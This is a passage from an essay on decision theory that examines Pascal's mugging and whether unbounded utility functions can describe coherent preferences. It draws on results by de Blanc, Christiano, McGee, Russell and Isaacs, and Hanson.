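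Buchak grants that Pettigrew's method is consistent, but denies that his numbers describe anything Rhoda cares about. In one of her examples, three outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6, and their adjusted values are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome ranks last. If we first subtract 3 from each utility, which should make no difference because the zero point is arbitrary, the adjusted values are 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome ranks last instead. Buchak thinks this happens because each of Pettigrew's numbers combines how much Rhoda values the outcome with how she feels about risk.

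Redescription is also open to the objection that it stops expected utility theory from ruling anything out. If an outcome can include any feature of the choice that led to it, we can explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to behave that way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that many respectable scientific theories make no predictions without further assumptions, and that we often have independent evidence of what people want. For example, we can safely assume that players at the world chess championship want to win. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restriction keeps the theory from becoming empty, but to apply it to Pascal we must decide whether it is rational to mind having backed a long shot, which expected utility theory cannot tell us.

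The same textbook acknowledges a further problem. Von Neumann's method finds the utility of an outcome by making it a prize in a lottery, but no lottery can offer the prize "Pascal loses his wallet without having taken any risk", because anyone who won it would have taken a risk. The textbook makes the same point about Machina's mother, who cannot toss a coin to decide which child will have the outcome "gets the treat without a coin toss". If outcomes include how they came about, the completeness axiom requires Pascal to rank gambles that could not exist. He may still have utilities, but we would need another way to find them, and the mugger could no longer work out from Pascal's ordinary gambles what he is committed to paying for a quadrillion happy days.

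## Whether an unbounded utility function describes a coherent preference

Suppose Pascal's utility rises in proportion to his happy days, without limit. The mugger's calculation covers only one unlikely story, which Pascal takes seriously because he cannot quite rule out magic. But he cannot quite rule out countless other stories either, and in many of them the reward is larger. To find the expected utility of paying, he has to add up the utilities from all these stories, each weighted by its probability, and the sum may be undefined.

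### A machine with no average

A machine could give Pascal 3 happy days with probability 1/2, 9 days with probability 1/4, 27 days with probability 1/8, and so on. The nth prize is 3^n days and has probability 2^(−n), so it adds (3/2)^n days to the expected total. The running total passes 1,300 days at the fifteenth prize and grows without limit, although the machine always gives a finite number of days.

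Now suppose the odd-numbered prizes are days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good. The running total goes −1.5, 0.75, −2.6, 2.4, −5.2, 6.2, and never settles on a value because the swings keep getting wider.

If Pascal's hypotheses about the world behave like these prizes, each of his options is a machine of this kind. His utility function can't rank paying above keeping the wallet if both have infinite expected utility, or if both totals swing forever without settling on a value to compare. It therefore expresses no preference for paying that could be genuine or mistaken.

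Hypotheses whose payoffs don't depend on whether Pascal pays add the same amount to both options, so he might try leaving them out of the comparison. But he also can't rule out beings who reward people for paying muggers, or beings who reward people for refusing. The difference in expected utility between paying and refusing may then be another sum that doesn't converge.

### De Blanc's theorem

Whether the sum settles depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the payoffs grow. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for one large class of agents they cannot fall fast enough. His agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. The theorem makes three assumptions:

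- The agent gives a probability above zero to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen so far. A hypothesis is computable if a program can work out what it predicts.
- The probability of each hypothesis stays above some positive floor, which another program can calculate from the hypothesis's place in a list of all programs.
- The agent's utility depends on the number it gets back, and is at least as large, in one direction or the other, as some computable function that grows without limit.

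If a utility function is unbounded and a program can calculate it, the expected utility of every input the agent has not yet tried does not converge, so it is undefined.

The proof depends on how large a number a short program can produce. Let B(x) be the largest number output by any of the first x programs in the list, not counting those that never finish. No computable function stays above B forever. For each program that outputs a huge number, another describes a world consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which the agent's next input brings a utility at least that large, positive or negative. The lower bound on the probabilities shrinks at a computable rate, so infinitely often the size of the utility is greater than 1 divided by the probability. Each of those hypotheses adds or subtracts at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

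De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that follow a policy over many rounds. If utility is unbounded above in a way a program can detect, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc assumed that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. He thought this might be his most questionable assumption and compared it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

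Yudkowsky's AI uses the kind of probabilities that the theorem describes, but it cares about deaths whether or not it perceives them, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The same difficulty probably arises anyway. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a program can pick a target utility at random and then search possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. An AI that considers every program has to consider this one. If so, the AI's utility function does not determine whether it should pay the mugger, which is a worse problem than being too willing to pay.

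### Improving every prize and ending up worse off

An agent could reply that it can prefer one gamble to another even where the expected utility calculation fails, because that calculation is only a tool. Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* tests this reply by working with preferences without assigning utilities.

Pascal's machine can illustrate the argument. Since Pascal counts every day equally, he prefers an even chance of 9 days or nothing to 3 days for certain, an even chance of 27 days or nothing to 9 for certain, and so on. Suppose we alter the machine so that it replaces each prize with the gamble he prefers:

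| Chance | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 days | Even chance of 9 days or nothing |
| 1/4 | 9 days | Even chance of 27 days or nothing |
| 1/8 | 27 days | Even chance of 81 days or nothing |
| … | … | … |

The altered machine gives 9 days with a probability of 1/4, 27 days with a probability of 1/8, and so on, and gives nothing the other half of the time. This is the original machine without the 3-day prize, so it is plainly worse, even though we improved every prize. Christiano's own lottery already has a half chance of nothing, so the same alteration gives back exactly the lottery he began with, and the agent has to prefer that lottery to an identical one.

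Unbounded utility here violates a principle that Christiano calls Dominance: replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better. An agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can keep the principle for lotteries with finitely many parts, but not for this machine.

The proof rearranges the probabilities of the prizes, which always add up to 1, and two machines that give the same prizes with the same probabilities are the same lottery. One commenter objected that the proof rearranges a series that does not converge, which can make almost anything seem to equal anything else, but the proof never adds up utilities.

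The machine that also hands out misery violates an even weaker principle, that a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing cannot be better than nothing. Its prizes are −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, each half as likely as the one before. If we pair the first prize with the second, Pascal has two chances in three of −3 and one in three of 9, which is worth 1 day on average. The third and fourth prizes together are worth 9 days, and every later pair is also good. But we can also leave the first prize, which is bad, by itself and pair the second with the third. That pair is worth −3 days, the next is worth −27, and every later pair is bad too. The machine is therefore better than nothing under the first grouping and worse than nothing under the second.

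Christiano originally thought it hard to name a more fundamental principle than this one, though he later became more sympathetic to giving it up. He suggested a more drastic response for someone committed to unbounded utilities: stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. The mugger's argument would then fail, because its first step requires Pascal to give a probability.

### McGee's bets

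Vann McGee's proof, published in 1999, turns the same weakness into a loss of money. It is a Dutch book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains as a set of bets that look fair one at a time but together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky described McGee's bets in *Trust in Bayes*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the payoffs, in units of utility, depend on which toss that is:

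| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | 1/4 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | 1/8 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | 1/16 |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | 1/32 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Bet 4 also pays 45 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the bets continue this way forever. Each bet has a positive expected gain, so an agent that judges them one at a time accepts them all. It then loses 1 unit no matter which toss produces the first tails. The bets require ever larger prizes, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent whose utility had a ceiling.

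Yudkowsky replied that the agent need not accept them all. However many bets it has taken, it does better on average by taking one more, so no number of bets is best. He concluded that a rational choice among infinitely many bets need not be the limit of rational choices among finitely many. He also argued that a ceiling on utility does not remove the difficulty. If your utility cannot exceed 1, someone can offer you 0.5 today, 0.75 if you wait until tomorrow, 0.875 if you wait another day, and so on, and if you always wait, you get nothing.

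*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments. Under one well-defined utility function, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best policy.

Neel Krishnaswami, who had cited McGee's proof in an earlier discussion, thought Yudkowsky had missed its point. An agent that judges bets one at a time assumes that the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their individual expected values. Krishnaswami argued that bounded utilities guarantee this, whereas with unbounded utilities the sum can be positive even when the agent is certain to lose. In his view, Yudkowsky was calling it rational to accept a Dutch book.

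Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, agree with Yudkowsky that Dutch books have no force when they require infinitely many bets. In one of their examples, which involves no chance, a bank gives Donald ten numbered roubles at noon on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45, and so on at ever shorter intervals, infinitely many times before one o'clock. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer, yet by one o'clock he has burned every rouble he received. Someone with bounded utility for roubles would also welcome each offer. Infinitely many choices can therefore ruin an agent with ordinary preferences, so McGee's bets are weak evidence against unbounded utility in particular.

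### Lin's trip to Long Beach

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an example in which the agent makes only two decisions. Lin values every dollar equally, however many she has, and holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game, whose prizes start at $2 and double with each toss. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, because the game would be worth n dollars if it stopped after n tosses, and the full game is better than that for every n.

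Someone in Long Beach offers to swap tickets with Lin and add $100. The other ticket, B, is for a separate play of the same game. The round trip costs $50, so she goes, expecting to end up with an equally good ticket and $50 more. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for B landed heads on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. Her own ticket, A, has not been played yet and is worth more to her than the $116 she would get by swapping, so she keeps it and goes home, having wasted $50 on the trip.

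The same thing would have happened whatever B paid, because every possible prize is finite. Lin could have known before she left that she would come home with ticket A and $50 less. Unlike McGee's victim, she had a good plan available, which was to stay at home.

Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Like the principle behind Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument, it requires you to prefer an option now if you would prefer it after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer was, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Lin would prefer A if she learned what B paid, whatever the amount, and would likewise prefer B if she learned what A paid. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

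Replacing "infinitely many" with "finitely many" in this principle gives essentially the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Defenders of the finite principle point out that agents who violate it choose plans sure to turn out worse than available alternatives, pay to avoid information, and reject advice from better-informed friends who share their goals. Russell and Isaacs show that Lin does all three. Her trouble resembles Rhoda's in the Allais paradox, but unlike Rhoda, Lin maximises expected utility whenever there are finitely many prizes.

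Like Rhoda, Lin could avoid the loss by choosing a plan and sticking to it. Russell and Isaacs call this "giving up", because decision theory would then guide her only once, when she chose the plan. Someone who accepts that defence for Lin should accept it for Rhoda too. So a defender of the mugger who calls Rhoda irrational because she is vulnerable to money pumps can't easily excuse an agent with unbounded utility.

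The principle rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, but it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who prefers any increase in her chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of going to the park. Her preferences satisfy the principle. Oddly, the principle could therefore allow the infinite reward of Pascal's Wager but not the mugger's endless series of better and better finite offers.

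Russell and Isaacs are not sure that the principle is right. They quote an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Methuselah says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a dollar, if the number of years were large enough. This preference seems "fine" to them, but it leads to all of Lin's problems. They also find it strange that reason would require us to become almost indifferent to our welfare in the very distant future.

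Their doubts leave open whether Methuselah is irrational. But what he says covers only chances of a single prize, and we can't tell from it whether he would go to Long Beach. A commenter on Christiano's post thought it was easy to say "I have unbounded utility" without connecting it to any way of making decisions.

### Leaving out the infinite lotteries

Christiano thinks the easiest way to avoid these results is to give up unbounded utility. But he adds that unbounded utility is a claim about what we prefer, so we may not be free to reject it just because it is inconvenient. An agent that keeps it has to give up something else.

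An agent with unbounded utility could limit the lotteries that its preferences cover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are consistent with unbounded utility when every lottery has finitely many prizes, and the mugger's offer has only a few. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) also allows lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, such as those that follow a bell curve, as long as their average is finite. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility too. Within such limits, a function that counts every happy day equally can describe a coherent preference, and an agent with that preference would rather pay the mugger than refuse.

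The drawback is that the agent has no preference about Pascal's machine, or about anything that might lead to it. If there is one chance in a trillion that someone will offer Pascal the machine tomorrow, and paying or refusing today affects whether he can accept, then the agent has no preference between paying and refusing today either. Under de Blanc's assumptions, the same is true of every choice.

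Christiano raises a similar difficulty for anyone who considers only finitely many outcomes at a time. If you may face infinitely many different decisions in your life, each with finitely many possible results, then your parents already faced infinitely many possible results when they decided how to bring you up. Another commenter suggested that physics might allow only finitely many outcomes in the future we can affect, in which case one of them would be the best and utility would be bounded above.

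In Bostrom's version, Pascal gives some probability to magical powers that could grant any finite amount of happiness, but he considers only the amount the mugger names. The mugger's argument depends on this restriction, and Pascal has no obvious reason to consider that story while ignoring others with larger payoffs.

### Putting a price on the machine

Alternatively, the agent could assign a utility to the machine directly, without working it out from the prizes. Suppose Pascal values it at 1,000 happy days. A simpler machine that gives only the first 15 prizes, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of about 1,311 days, so he prefers it to 1,000 days for certain. The full machine gives the same prizes and more, so he should like it even better, which contradicts the value he assigned. The same problem arises for any finite number of days he chooses.

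He could say instead that the machine has infinite utility. But it always pays out a finite number of days, so it must be worse than any outcome that is better than every finite number of days. Russell and Isaacs show that no kind of number works as the machine's utility, including infinite and infinitesimal numbers, because a guaranteed outcome with that utility is always either better or worse than the machine.

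If Pascal treats every gamble with an infinite expected value as equally good, then a one-in-a-million chance of using the machine is as good as using it for certain, and he wouldn't mind losing a thousand happy days first. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, although one commenter asked why anyone who already expected an infinite amount should care about getting more. Pascal would also have no reason to hand over his wallet if he had some chance of reaching the machine whether he paid or refused, because the two options would be equally good.

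### Doubt that grows with the promise

The remaining way to avoid this problem is to make a promise less probable as its size grows, as Hanson proposed. The probability must fall faster than the prize grows. If the chance of 3^n happy days is 1 in 3^n, each prize adds one day to the expected total, which still grows without limit. An agent with these probabilities might refuse any single promise, but it could not assign a finite value to all of them together. Multiplying the machine's original odds of 1 in 2^n by 1/3^n instead gives the nth prize a probability of 1 in 6^n, and all the prizes together are then worth one day in expectation.

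De Blanc's theorem does not apply if the penalty on large payoffs is steep enough, because the penalty removes the computable lower bound on probabilities that the theorem requires. To know how far to lower a hypothesis's probability, the agent must know how large a payoff the hypothesis leads to, and no program can compute an upper limit on that payoff for every hypothesis.

The reason for the penalty determines whether it changes the agent's beliefs merely to protect its utilities. Hanson's reason is a claim about the world, that few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. Someone who cares nothing for those others has just as much reason to accept it. But if we lowered a probability only because the outcome has a high utility, Pascal and a neighbour who wants no more than a hundred years of life would have to disagree about whether the mugger has magic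 powers, although they have the same evidence. Pascal would doubt the mugger because of how much he wants the prize, which has no bearing on whether the mugger can deliver it.

Hanson's reason also fails to cover every case. Bostrom's mugger offers extra days to Pascal alone, so the offer doesn't put Pascal in the unlikely position of controlling many people's fates. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the penalty also misses the value of whole universes, because 3^^^3 people could exist and all make ordinary decisions, with nobody in an unusual position of power. Christiano thought his own beliefs about how many happy people there are might already have no finite average. Another participant still suspected a better theory of probability would make the enormous gambles less likely than their short descriptions suggest, but admitted that this was "a wild guess".

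### Drained without a Dutch book

Unlike Lin's trip, Pascal's payments in the alley don't guarantee a loss. Suppose he owns 50,000 times as much as his wallet holds, and pays 50,000 unconnected muggers on the original terms. The chance that at least one of them keeps his promise is about one in 200 billion, but by his own figures Pascal gains almost 5 million happy days on average. He will almost certainly end up with nothing, but he knew that when he started. Someone who buys fire insurance for 50 years and never has a fire has also lost money at every step, but hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

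The muggers know that they are lying, so they can be certain of taking everything. But anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more, even a gambler with consistent preferences who bets on a fixed race. A Dutch book is supposed to work even if the person offering the bets knows no more than the victim.

Pascal's ruin does not prove that his preferences are inconsistent, but he can consider that outcome in advance. If he would rather keep what he owns than take one chance in 200 billion of an immensely long life, a utility function that gives every day of life equal weight misdescribes his preferences.

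### Pascal plans for tomorrow

Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* and asks what Pascal should do if he might miscalculate. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people with unbounded utility functions. Pascal is unworried because he expects to judge each mugger's honesty correctly and to accept only offers worth more than his wallet. Given his current beliefs and values, he should therefore plan to accept those offers.

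Arnauld asks what happens if Pascal misjudges the chance that a mugger is honest. Suppose the chance is one in 10^16 for half the muggers and one in 10^20 for the other half, and Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is no better than a coin toss. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate, then offers enough days to make the deal seem worth 1.5 Utils in exchange for a wallet worth 1 Util. Whatever Pascal estimates, the true chance that the mugger is honest averages about one in 2 × 10^16.

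| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | What the offer seems worth | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 Utils | 0.75 Utils |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 Utils | About 7,500 Utils |

A surprisingly low estimate of a mugger's honesty is probably too low, and the mugger has raised his promise to make up for it. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem less honest and refuse those who seem more honest. Pascal objects that if his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average. Arnauld replies that actual estimates are worth something, and that Pascal could also misjudge how much to trust them.

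In a more realistic version, Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors make his guesses too high on average. If the true chance is one in 10^15, and he is equally likely to guess one in 10^14, 10^15 or 10^16, his average guess is 3.7 times the true chance. He should mark down his higher estimates, which protects him from some offers, but he should still mark up the very low ones. However unreliable he is, the correction is finite, and a large enough promised reward can outweigh it.

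Arnauld thinks the lesson matters more for people trying to do good than for people who meet muggers. A donor choosing between bednets and a speculative project may overestimate the project's tiny chance of success, even if nobody is trying to cheat them. The possibility of error is a reason to discount the estimate, but not to refuse every project that is unlikely to succeed.

At the end of the dialogue, Arnauld asks how confident Pascal is about his utilities. A commenter under *Trust in Bayes* had asked whether someone unsure if their utility is bounded should assume it isn't, since more would then be at stake. That reasoning would let the mugger win against anyone who wasn't certain their utility was bounded. But saying that more is at stake requires comparing the units of two different utility functions, and Pascal's preferences don't determine how many Utils on one scale equal a Util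 on the other. He can learn more about which function is his by asking himself whether he would take the coin tosses for ever longer lives, or make Lin's trip to Long Beach.
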